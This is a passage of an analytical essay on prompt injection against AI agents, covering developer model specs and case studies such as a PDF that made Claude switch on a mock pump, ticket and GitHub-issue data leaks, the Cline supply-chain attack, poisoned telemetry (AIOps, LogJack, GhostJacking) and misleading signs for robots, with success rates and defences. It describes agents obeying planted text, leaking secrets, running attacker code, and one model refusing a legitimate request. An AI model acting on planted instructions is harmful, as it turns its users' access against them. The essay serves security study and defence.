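The leading developers have written rules for such text. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version from 2024, gives the spec's order of authority as the platform (OpenAI itself), then the application developer, the user and finally tools. By default, the model was to treat quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions in them as "information rather than instructions to follow".

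OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relied on a chain of command to settle conflicts. The October 2026 revision puts more weight on intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, says the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI did add manipulation by third parties as a separate category in its list of sources of risk, which previously included only misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions.

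The 2024 rule handles bare commands correctly. The agent treats a ticket's order to raise the setpoint as information that somebody wants it raised, and need not act on it. Because the rule is a default, it also allows delegation, though the agent must still work out how much the operator meant to delegate. The rule doesn't protect against false information. The gurgling ticket is already information, so an agent following the rule will still raise the setpoint if it believes the report.

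The 2026 revision makes such information more important. Newsroom America describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other contextual evidence to understand what people want. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that the new guidance also covers context from tools. An agent needs this evidence to be useful, but the guidance to use it makes the second premise of the argument official. As a partial safeguard, the revision warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and the model is supposed to raise doubts with the user instead of acting on its own prediction. That would help if the agent suspected the ticket, but not if the ticket made the right action seem obvious.

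Anthropic's approach relies more on judgment. Askell and colleagues list Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Someone who writes a public ticket is none of these, so Claude need not obey the ticket. Askell and colleagues also distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and want it to reflect people's deeper interests and intentions. This again addresses the bare command, but the agent still depends on its evidence about what those intentions require. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz includes false claims of authority and prompt injections among the specific questions such a document must address.

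OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. But the gurgling ticket would be a problem even for a model that behaved exactly as its developer describes.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, but they write that clear rules make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. They add that rules lead to poor results in situations the rules weren't written for. Rules help against manipulation because they can make a fact irrelevant to the decision, so that lying about it achieves nothing. Suppose an attacker plants a claim that Station 4 is only a simulation, so that an overflow there would not matter. The revised Model Spec, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task appears to be part of a simulation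 or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Under the chain of command, a stranger's ticket should not count as such an instruction. No comparable rule could cover the gurgling pump, because the agent has to consider whether the pumps are damaged in order to look after them.

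## Instructions planted in documents, tickets and code

The pseudonymous security blogger veganmosfet has tested a small version of the hypothetical pump station scenario. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* describes an experiment from July 2025 in which a PDF led an AI assistant to send a command to a mock industrial control system, although the user had asked only for a summary. Other researchers have carried out similar attacks using support tickets and code repositories, and in 2026 an attacker used the technique against a real company.

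### A PDF and a mock pump

The assistant was Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It used an open-source connector for Siemens WinCC, a SCADA system, which is software for supervising and controlling plant equipment. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving language models access to tools and data, and let the model read and change control values. It was connected to a simple imitation of WinCC that veganmosfet wrote.

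In the scenario, an engineer uses the same assistant for plant work and ordinary email. The engineer receives a PDF that looks like a request for a pay rise but also contains an encoded instruction, in tiny white letters on a white background, to switch on a pump. When asked for a summary, Claude summarised the pay request and also issued a tool call to switch on the pump. Anyone who could email the engineer could have sent the PDF, and the call used the engineer's access to the control system.

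The damaged machinery in the write-up was part of the test's fictional scenario, and no real pump was involved. The test covered one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and there is no count of failed attempts. Claude Desktop would normally have asked for confirmation before changing a value, but the engineer in the scenario had already clicked "always accept".

*Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, a follow-up from November 2025, covered more models. For it, veganmosfet wrote a simple agent that could fetch web pages and operate another mock pump, then had six models fetch or summarise a page containing invisible instructions. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to OpenAI's GPT-5. All six switched the pump on, even though their standing instructions told them to prefer read-only commands unless explicitly asked, and the pump tool's description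 warned that it controlled real industrial equipment.

The same hidden text worked on all four open-weight models. GPT-4o needed different text, and GPT-5 took the most effort because it refused to change values without explicit permission. The page that finally worked on GPT-5 disguised the change as a step in a puzzle and claimed no real equipment was connected.

None of the six models was immune, but these results don't show how often each would fail, because veganmosfet reports no success rates and tailored the text to the models that resisted. The agent also had no permission checks, so it executed any tool call the model produced. The blogger advises removing every tool that can change a value and disabling such changes in the SCADA system.

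### Support tickets

Strangers can write to a support desk, so an attacker doesn't have to reach the right person, as they would when sending a PDF. In June 2025, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, by Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, demonstrated an attack through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's software for handling support requests. The three work for Cato Networks, a security company that sells a product for controlling such tools.

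In a demonstration by Waizel and colleagues, an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer uses a Claude model, connected to Atlassian's systems through MCP, to process the ticket. The model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data that the outsider is not allowed to see, and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The outsider never connects to the MCP server. They also found many companies' support portals through an ordinary web search, but did not test whether those companies had connected an AI model to them.

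Atlassian warns customers that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". Snyk's *Cursor Jira MCP Vulnerability Explained* (2025) summarises a similar attack that Marina Simakov of the security firm Zenity Labs published in August 2025. A malicious Jira ticket compromised Cursor, an AI coding assistant, which put a software developer at risk rather than a support engineer.

A demonstration by the security company General Analysis shows most clearly how the choice of credential matters. It involved Supabase, a service that hosts databases for other companies' applications. As Willison (2025) describes the scenario, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out who could do what:

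- The customer who wrote the ticket could create tickets and messages, and nothing else.
- The human support worker could read tickets and reply to them, but had no access to sensitive tables.
- The developer's agent connected with a special key that bypasses the database's rules about who may see which rows.

Instructions in the ticket led the agent to copy private data from the database into the ticket, where the customer could read it. The database would have refused the same request from the customer or the support worker, but it accepted the agent's request because the agent's key allowed it. As at Tymshare, nobody broke the access rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that this could happen with the default MCP server, in a test set up for the purpose.

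If the agent had read the tickets with the support worker's role, it could not have opened the sensitive tables, whatever the ticket told it to do. That role was sufficient for the developer's task, which was to look at tickets.

Willison describes these attacks as requiring three things together, which are access to private data, exposure to instructions from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft. veganmosfet points out that an attacker who wants to switch on a pump needs less, because no data has to be sent out. Blocking an agent's outgoing messages can therefore protect a customer database, but it doesn't stop an attacker from switching on a pump.

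### Code repositories and build pipelines

On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, anyone with an account can usually report a problem in a public project by opening an "issue". In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed what could happen when an agent reads such an issue.

The company set up a demonstration account with a public code repository and several private ones. An outsider planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, Anthropic's newest large model at the time, to look at the open issues. Claude used the owner's GitHub access to read the private repositories and publish some of their contents in a proposed change to the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

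Invariant Labs stresses that GitHub's connector worked correctly, so GitHub alone could not fix the problem by patching the connector. Invariant, which sells software for enforcing such rules, recommends a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also block a developer with a good reason to use two repositories in one task.

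The owner in that demonstration was present, but many projects also run agents automatically in their build pipelines, which test and publish software. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the security company Aikido found a vulnerability of this type in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Whenever somebody opened an issue there, an automated GitHub workflow sent it to a Gemini model for review.

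Google had taken two sensible precautions. It limited the model to a few commands, mainly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, and it passed the issue's text through a variable, which prevents the computer from running any of that text directly as a command. But the text still reached the model, which the workflow had given access to several secret keys. Hidden instructions led the model to edit the issue so that it displayed two of those keys. The limit on commands did not prevent this because it allowed the model to edit issues.

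Aikido ran this test on a private copy with dummy credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Daelman adds that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, and warns about a setting in Anthropic's Claude Code action, a ready-made component for such workflows. The action normally runs only when the person who triggers it has permission to change the repository, but this setting lets anybody trigger it. With the setting on, Aikido could almost always make the agent leak a secret token that gives its holder privileged access.

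### The attack on Cline

Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, reported Aikido's findings on 4 December 2025. On 21 December, Cline, the maker of an AI coding assistant, added a workflow with the setting that Aikido had warned about. The workflow had Claude sort incoming issues, and it also let Claude run arbitrary commands on the temporary computer that did the work. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could get from the title of an issue to the computers of Cline's users:

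1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title, and Claude runs the attacker's code.
2. The code places tampered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's workflows share.
3. The nightly release workflow loads the tampered files. This workflow holds the tokens for publishing Cline's software, so the attacker's code can copy them.
4. The attacker uses a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry from which developers install software.

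The security researcher Adnan Khan found this route and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Khan tested it only on a copy of the project, according to a statement collected in the AI Incident Database, but the copy was public. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) uses archived GitHub records to trace what happened next. Someone evidently found Khan's tests and, on 28 January, opened an issue in Cline's real repository with text copied from them. The issue's title presented installing a helper program as a necessary step in sorting the issue. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes later.

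Cline did nothing about Khan's report for 39 days. When Khan published the findings on 9 February, the company removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's package, which stayed available for about eight hours.

The only change in the altered version was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected than the title suggests, since automated systems download packages too. Cline describes the impact on users as low, while Bargury objects to the company's low severity rating. Both have a point, because OpenClaw did little harm, but whoever held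 the token could have sent real malware to the same users. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving that the attack worked. The same account had tried an older kind of command injection, which involved no AI model, on another company's test repository the day before.

Two programs acted as confused deputies here. The first was the agent that sorted issues. Its listed permissions only let it read the code and write to issues, but it could also reach the shared cache. The second was the release workflow, which contained no language model and used its publishing rights on files that the attacker had supplied. The last step was theft, because by then the attacker had the token and needed no deputy. Removing the agent therefore came too late, as the token kept working for another eight days.

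Cline concluded that giving a model such access while it reads outsiders' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The company removed its AI sorting workflows, stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run. The last two changes don't concern AI and would have protected the publishing rights even if the agent had obeyed the planted title.

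### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This much larger attack also involved the company's own AI tool, but the tool played a different role. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, summarises the exchange's first incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the engineer's computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer "plus an internal AI tool" to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine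 days later, they ran a malicious script from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other, and money began to leave the exchange.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. But in the article's more detailed sequence, the tool only helped the attackers reach two more computers, and they used the script and stolen credentials for the rest of the attack.

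Whether the tool was a confused deputy depends on what it was allowed to do. Suppose the attackers operated it from the second engineer's computer, pretending to be that engineer. If the engineer's own account could already reach the wallet developers' systems, the attackers had taken over a legitimate user's access, and the tool only made that access more convenient to use. If the tool could reach systems that the engineer could not, it was a confused deputy under Siu and colleagues' formula, even though nobody planted any text.

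The published accounts don't describe the tool's permissions, so the second possibility remains open. According to those accounts, the attackers used the tool from a computer they already controlled. The accounts mention no planted instructions. On this evidence, "taken over" describes what happened to the tool more accurately than "tricked".

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the AI tool was the only new element and that no other step "required a model". Segal listed an overly broad permission to deploy software among the older elements. Segal is an outside expert interpreting the public report, but this interpretation fits the sequence of events. It also means that a better defence against planted text would probably not have protected Binance.

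In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security demonstrated a clearer case of a confused deputy, without planted text. Any other extension in a user's browser could forge a click and start one of the built-in tasks of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant never checked that the click was real. It could then read the user's Gmail for an extension that had no access to it. An ordinary programming fix can solve this problem, because the software only has to tell a real click from a forged one.

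### How common the attacks are

The available figures mostly count systems that attackers could exploit. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions* finds AI components from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in thousands of public workflows, and widespread misconfigurations in projects that GitHub users had bookmarked more than 200,000 times in total. The five Fortune 500 companies that Aikido reported also had vulnerable setups. The 4,000 downloads of Cline's altered program came from a single attack.

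None of these figures tracks the number of planted instructions over time, so they can't show how fast such attacks are growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way. This is a sign of interest, but it doesn't show that criminals have used the tools successfully, and even successful use wouldn't establish a growth rate.

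Some attacks are also much easier to discover than others. Bargury could recover the deleted GitHub issue that targeted Cline because independent archives record public activity on the site. No public archive holds a company's support tickets or its engineers' email, so outsiders will normally learn of instructions planted there only if the company notices and discloses them.

### Common features and physical equipment

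In every case of planted text, the attacker wrote somewhere open to outsiders, and the agent used valid credentials while doing routine work such as summarising a document or sorting bug reports.

The agents also had more authority than their tasks required. Summarising a PDF doesn't require control of a pump, and sorting bug reports doesn't require permission to run arbitrary programs. Limiting each agent to the permissions its task required would have stopped most of these attacks, even if the model obeyed every planted instruction. The attacks are therefore weaker evidence about harder cases, such as the maintenance ticket at Station 4, where the agent needs permission to change the setpoint to do its job.

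Most of the planted texts were also simply commands, sometimes with a false reason attached, as in the issue that targeted Cline. None of the attacks relied on false information alone, though that is the main danger when an agent diagnoses faults from logs and sensor readings.

None of the cases reached physical equipment. Only veganmosfet's two experiments targeted industrial controls, and both used mock-ups. All the models in those experiments issued the command, so the lack of physical cases doesn't show that models are more careful with pumps than with databases. A simpler explanation is that few plant operators have so far given an agent both outside text to read and permission to change control values. An operator whose agent had been tricked might also have kept quiet about it.

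## Manipulated logs, telemetry and sensor readings

A company's own software writes logs to record what it has done, whereas tickets and emails let outsiders write to the company. A visitor with no account can't edit a log directly, but can cause the software to write an entry and can often choose some of the words in it.

If someone requests a page that doesn't exist on the water utility's website, the web server refuses and adds a line to its error log with the time, the visitor's network address and the address of the missing page. The page address helps engineers find broken links, but the visitor chooses it and can put a whole sentence in it. A failed login often leaves the attempted username in the log too. The server is working correctly in both cases, since an error log is of little use without the input that caused the error.

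A system's telemetry consists of the logs, measurements and request traces that record its state. Some companies now have AI agents read telemetry when a service fails, find the cause, and recommend or carry out a repair. Such an agent may have the authority to change servers, and some of the telemetry it relies on contains text written by strangers.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

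*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., USENIX Security 2026) tested whether an outsider could control such an agent through its telemetry. "AIOps" is the industry's name for using AI to run computer systems. The paper first appeared in August 2025, so the models it tested are now old.

Their attacker can use the target's public website or programming interface and has no other access. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses, which details of a request the system records, or whether a person approves repairs. Earlier studies of falsified telemetry had assumed an attacker who was already partly inside the system. In the main tests, the defender has no protection against this kind of attack. It has four stages:

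1. The attacker studies the public site, works out what software it runs, and picks a harmful "repair" that would look plausible there.
2. An automated tool sends many faulty requests containing the attacker's text, so that some of it ends up in the telemetry.
3. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent. The agent collects telemetry and reads the planted text along with everything else.
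4. If the agent makes the repair, or an engineer makes it on the agent's advice, the attacker exploits the new weakness.

Setting off an alarm, which intruders normally try to avoid, helps the attacker here because it starts the agent. The flood of errors is also the fault that the planted text claims to explain. In one run against a test social network, the tool sent 120 requests and left 29 records containing the attacker's text.

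The full evaluation used three test applications (the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system), two agent designs (ReAct and Flash) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, going back to a version with a known security flaw, or weakening a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. They counted an attack as successful when another language model judged that the agent's repair matched the attacker's. They checked 20 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes. The success rate is therefore the share of trials in which the agent chose the harmful repair, whether or not anyone then broke into the system.

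The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. Its success rate was lowest on the hotel system, at 82%, because that system recorded only request URLs, and URL encoding garbled the text. The online shop recorded little of what the tool sent, with about 5.5 altered records per 100 requests, but the attack still succeeded there in 92% of trials, so an attacker who doesn't know what a system records can try everything.

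The attack success rate was 84% against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues also tested agents that check the system on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert. There, the attacker succeeded in 11 of 15 trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, which had proved the hardest combination to attack.

### Why a false diagnosis worked where commands failed

The planted text had two parts, a false explanation for the errors and a recommended fix. To test whether the explanation mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with each of ten standard prompt-injection openings, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and kept the same harmful fix. They tried each opening three times on the social network, using GPT-4o with ReAct, the combination that earlier results suggested was the easiest target.

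None of these attempts worked. In 53.6% of them, the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. In 42.9%, it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, and in the rest it ran out of steps. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%, but chance can't explain the gap between 10% and 90%.

Pasquini and colleagues attribute the failures to training that teaches models to resist well-known injection attempts. A planted false diagnosis looks different from these attempts because it supplies the cause and repair that the operator asked for, so the agent can accept it without abandoning the operator's goal. The researchers call the technique "adversarial reward-hacking". In reward hacking, an agent meets its stated objective by a shortcut that its designers didn't intend, and here the attacker provides the shortcut.

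This is the closest experimental test so far of the earlier argument about faithful agents. However, the planted text combines two of the three kinds of planted content, a false fact and something close to an instruction, because it also names the repair. Pasquini and colleagues did not test a false cause without a recommended fix, so their results don't show how much effect the false cause had by itself.

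The agents could also have noticed the deception because, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, a web server has no reason to put repair advice in a record of a failed request. The invented report of a gurgling pump, by contrast, could match a true one word for word. A careful engineer would probably find the server's entry odd, and GPT-4.1 noticed such oddities more often than GPT-4o, so better models may reject these particular texts. An attacker could respond with subtler evidence, such as a pattern of failures that points to the wrong component, but the study doesn't show how well that would work.

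In one demonstration, the agent read several measurements before reaching the planted text at its fifth step. It adopted the attacker's explanation and added the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied. This detail made the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

Existing detectors caught few of the false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 flagged none, and DataSentinel, a research detector, flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry, so they seem to target a different kind of text.

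### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that identifies which telemetry fields outsiders can fill, rather than trying to decide whether text is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack tool against the company's own application, with a unique marker string in place of the attacker's text. If a telemetry record then contains the marker, outsiders can fill the field where it appears. For each such record, a language model writes a template that separates this field from the parts the software writes.

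Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares the telemetry with the templates and replaces the outsider's text with a neutral placeholder. If someone tries to log in with a paragraph of repair advice as the username, the agent sees a failed login by User#12. The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still link forty failures to one user. Engineers can still read the original record.

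The idea resembles parameterised queries, but AIOpsShield goes further and withholds the outsider's part of the record from the model.

When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. They also tested whether the defence hindered the agent's normal work, using twelve diagnosis and repair tasks without any attack. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But all twelve tasks came from two faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose and fix both without knowing what visitors typed.

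The defence depends on visitors' text rarely being needed to diagnose a fault. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashes a payment program, the placeholder would hide the cause. The defence also depends on the defender being able to list every format the telemetry will take, and on the records being regular enough for templates to match. Pasquini and colleagues accept that it may fail on records that lack this regularity, and they recommend checking the templates by hand. A new software release could also introduce records that no template covers.

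The repeated attacks used the original method, so they don't show what an attacker could do by searching for gaps in the templates. AIOpsShield also covers only telemetry, so an agent that reads tickets too would need other protection for those. Even in telemetry, a placeholder hides an outsider's words but not the number of errors they caused, so somebody who sends thousands of faulty requests to one part of a site can still make that part look broken.

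### LogJack and differences between models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models in April 2026 on a benchmark of 32 attack texts and 10 harmless ones, placed in realistic application logs, error reports, build output and similar records in Amazon's cloud. Each model acted as a debugging assistant that could read these records and issue commands. The test software intercepted the commands without running them, so the results count attempted commands.

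Shah ran each attack text five times per model under each of three sets of standing instructions, for a total of 160 trials per model in each condition. The "active" instructions let the agent investigate and fix problems, while the "passive" ones told it to report its findings and not to execute any fixes. The table gives the share of trials in which each model issued the planted command word for word, and the share in which it issued any command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. The last column gives the second share for the harmless records, with 50 trials per model.

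| Model | Planted command, active | Planted command, told not to execute fixes | Any dangerous command, active | Any dangerous command, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
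| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it issued a different dangerous command that it came up with itself. It issued no dangerous commands on the harmless records, which suggests that the planted text affected its behaviour. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records than on attack records, so its 15.6% rate may have little to do with the attacks. Shah's software used pattern matching to detect dangerous commands, a method Shah calls brittle, and some of the commands it flagged may have been reasonable repairs.

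Models sometimes acted on an attack even after recognising it. Sonnet flagged an injection in 71.9% of trials and Opus in 80%, but both still issued some dangerous commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a production system.

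Telling agents not to execute fixes worked very well for every model except Llama, which still issued the planted command in 30% of trials. However, an agent that follows this instruction no longer repairs anything, and its report may still recommend the planted command to an engineer. Shah scored only the commands, not the reports, whereas Pasquini and colleagues counted such recommendations as successful attacks. A company that wants only reports could get the same protection more reliably by not giving the agent any tools that can make changes, as Shah also recommends.

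Six of the attack texts were written to make the agent download or run an outsider's code. Six of the eight models issued such a command at least once in the active condition, and the two Claude models never did. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 trials.

The cloud providers' filters missed almost all of the 32 attack texts. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one, Google's Model Armor detected none, and Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also detected one, but wrongly flagged a harmless record. All the filters detected the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log entries, apparently because timestamps and error messages had made the commands look like ordinary operational text. Models showed a similar weakness. GPT-4o resisted a text with an obvious override marker in all five trials, but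 obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure in all five.

Shah wrote the attack texts and put them directly into the records, so LogJack measures what happens after an attacker's text reaches a log. Some of the records, such as incident reports and build output, would be harder for an anonymous visitor to influence than a web server's error log.

### Zero per cent and ninety per cent for the same model

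Sonnet 4.6's score of 0% soon stopped being a reliable sign of safety. In August 2026, researchers from the security company Tenet presented an attack called GhostJacking at the DEF CON security conference. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6.

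The attack starts with a web request that a company's Cloudflare firewall blocks. The firewall still logs the request, including text that the sender disguised as the output of a security scanner. An engineer later asks an agent to review the logged errors and fix them. In Tenet's demonstration with Cursor, the agent treated the planted text as a real finding and changed the domain records, which would let the attacker redirect the company's web and email traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) adds that Tenet used the setup Cloudflare recommends.

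The two results for Sonnet are compatible. Shah used a fixed set of texts and counted only exact copies of the planted command, while Tenet wrote its text for a particular setup in which the user had asked for fixes. SC Media doesn't give the number of trials behind the 90% figure, so the figure may be imprecise. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that a model scoring 0% on a benchmark will resist other attacks.

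Tenet also showed that one agent can pass planted text to another as its own analysis. Sentry, a service that collects software errors, accepts reports from anyone who has a site's reporting key, and Tenet found nearly 2,400 such keys publicly exposed. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, analyses the reports. When Cursor asked Sentry about an error that Tenet had planted, Seer included the attacker's "resolution" in its analysis. Cursor trusted it as Seer's finding and ran the attacker's program. A rule against trusting outsiders' error reports might not have applied to an analysis from Sentry's own agent.

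Some attempts fail. When the security company Eye Security planted text in the logs of OpenClaw, the open-source agent that also appeared in the Cline attack, the agent raised an alert and ran no commands.

Sonnet 4.6 is no longer new either, and there appear to be no comparable tests of models released later in 2026. GPT-4.1's improvement over GPT-4o suggests that newer models would do better against the old attack texts, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle texts that an attacker develops against them.

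### Logs that security analysts read

Security teams use language models to sort and summarise logs of suspected attacks, and attackers write much of the text in those logs. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on this work in May 2026, without tools. Plain orders to ignore instructions never made it label an attack as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a fake administrator's note, did so for 68% of malicious entries when the model had no defences. Text that imitated the log's structure distorted 96% of summaries, usually by making the model leave out or play down the attack. Across all attacks and tasks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defences to 11.8% with the strongest.

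Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found higher attack success rates on three commercial models, up to 88.2%. After they combined several defences, 8.4% of attacks still worked. Splitting the planted text across several log entries, so that no single entry would trigger a filter, worked in 76.4% of cases.

Karanjai and colleagues call this an inherent confused deputy vulnerability, but the term fits only loosely when the model has no tools and just writes summaries, because such a model has no authority over the network that an attacker could misuse. The analyst has that authority, and a misleading summary may keep the analyst from using it.

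### Words in sensor data

Sensor data is more complicated because it can include both text and numbers. A pump station's level sensor might send a reading in metres, a device name and a free-text maintenance note. As with logs, someone who can edit the name or the note can plant an instruction there, and a template could remove it. There appear to be no published tests of this on language-model agents that control industrial equipment, so the log studies are the nearest evidence.

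In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) simulated a robot that reads a label on an object, passes the words to a language model and drives to one of two zones. Dorzhiev tested three kinds of altered label on five models, with 100 runs of each. On average, the robot went to the attacker's zone in 83.5% of runs. Two small models never followed labels with an explicit override but always followed the other two kinds.

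These rates are not very surprising, because the robot takes its destination from the label even when nobody is attacking it. Anyone who could replace the label could therefore redirect the robot with an ordinary instruction. A better design would take the destination from the operator and use the label only to identify the object.

### Signs in front of cameras

Models that accept images can read text anywhere in a camera's view. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs to mislead four systems: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a drone searching for a police car, a driving agent, and a small robotic vehicle facing an obstacle. They used an automated search to find effective wording and colours, then tested the signs on new images. For the robotic vehicle, they printed the signs and photographed them with its camera.

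The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, without and with a sign. InternVL2.5 is a small open-weight model.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Follow the wrong car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Take the wrong driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
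| Drive at the obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Drive at the obstacle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 made many of these mistakes even when no sign was present, so the attack accounts for only part of its rates in the last column. GPT-4o made almost none without a sign, but was easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better ability to read text.

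The signs sometimes worked as evidence about the scene rather than as commands. In one example with the robotic vehicle, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted that driving forward could cause a collision. It then told the vehicle to proceed, on the grounds that the sign suggested this was safe. In the search for the police car, the attacker put police lettering on an ordinary car, which gave false information but no instruction. A human searching from the air might well have made the same mistake.

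Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, separate two ways in which a model can be robust. They tested 20 notes on models that plan the movements of a sorting robot, and examined the models' written reasoning. A note almost never worked unless the model mentioned it, but models often mentioned a note without following it. The risk is therefore roughly

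$$P(\text{misled}) \approx P(\text{notices the note}) \times P(\text{defers to it} \mid \text{notices it}).$$

Models differed in both factors. A model that reads poorly can look secure because the first factor is small, but it will lose that protection when its developer improves its reading ability.

An agent should not ignore every sign it sees, because some are useful. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. A user asked it to put a toy in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that the toy's paint was still wet. The model ignored the warning and moved the toy. In a second test, the words on a nearby artwork made the model raise a safety alert and refuse a legitimate request. These are only two cases, but the same model made opposite errors in them, so making it more or less obedient to signs would not have fixed both.

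### False numbers

A false sensor reading, such as 2.1 metres, contains no instruction for a model to resist or a filter to detect. A defence like AIOpsShield can't replace it with a placeholder either, because the agent needs the number.

Dorzhiev's study includes a direct test of false measurements. The simulated robot had a laser scanner that measured the distance to objects all around it. Ordinary software converted the measurements into a short description, listing which of eight directions were clear, and put this into the model's standing instructions. Dorzhiev fed in false measurements of three kinds, 30 times each, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash choosing the robot's movements:

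- With a false obstacle in front, the robot turned left.
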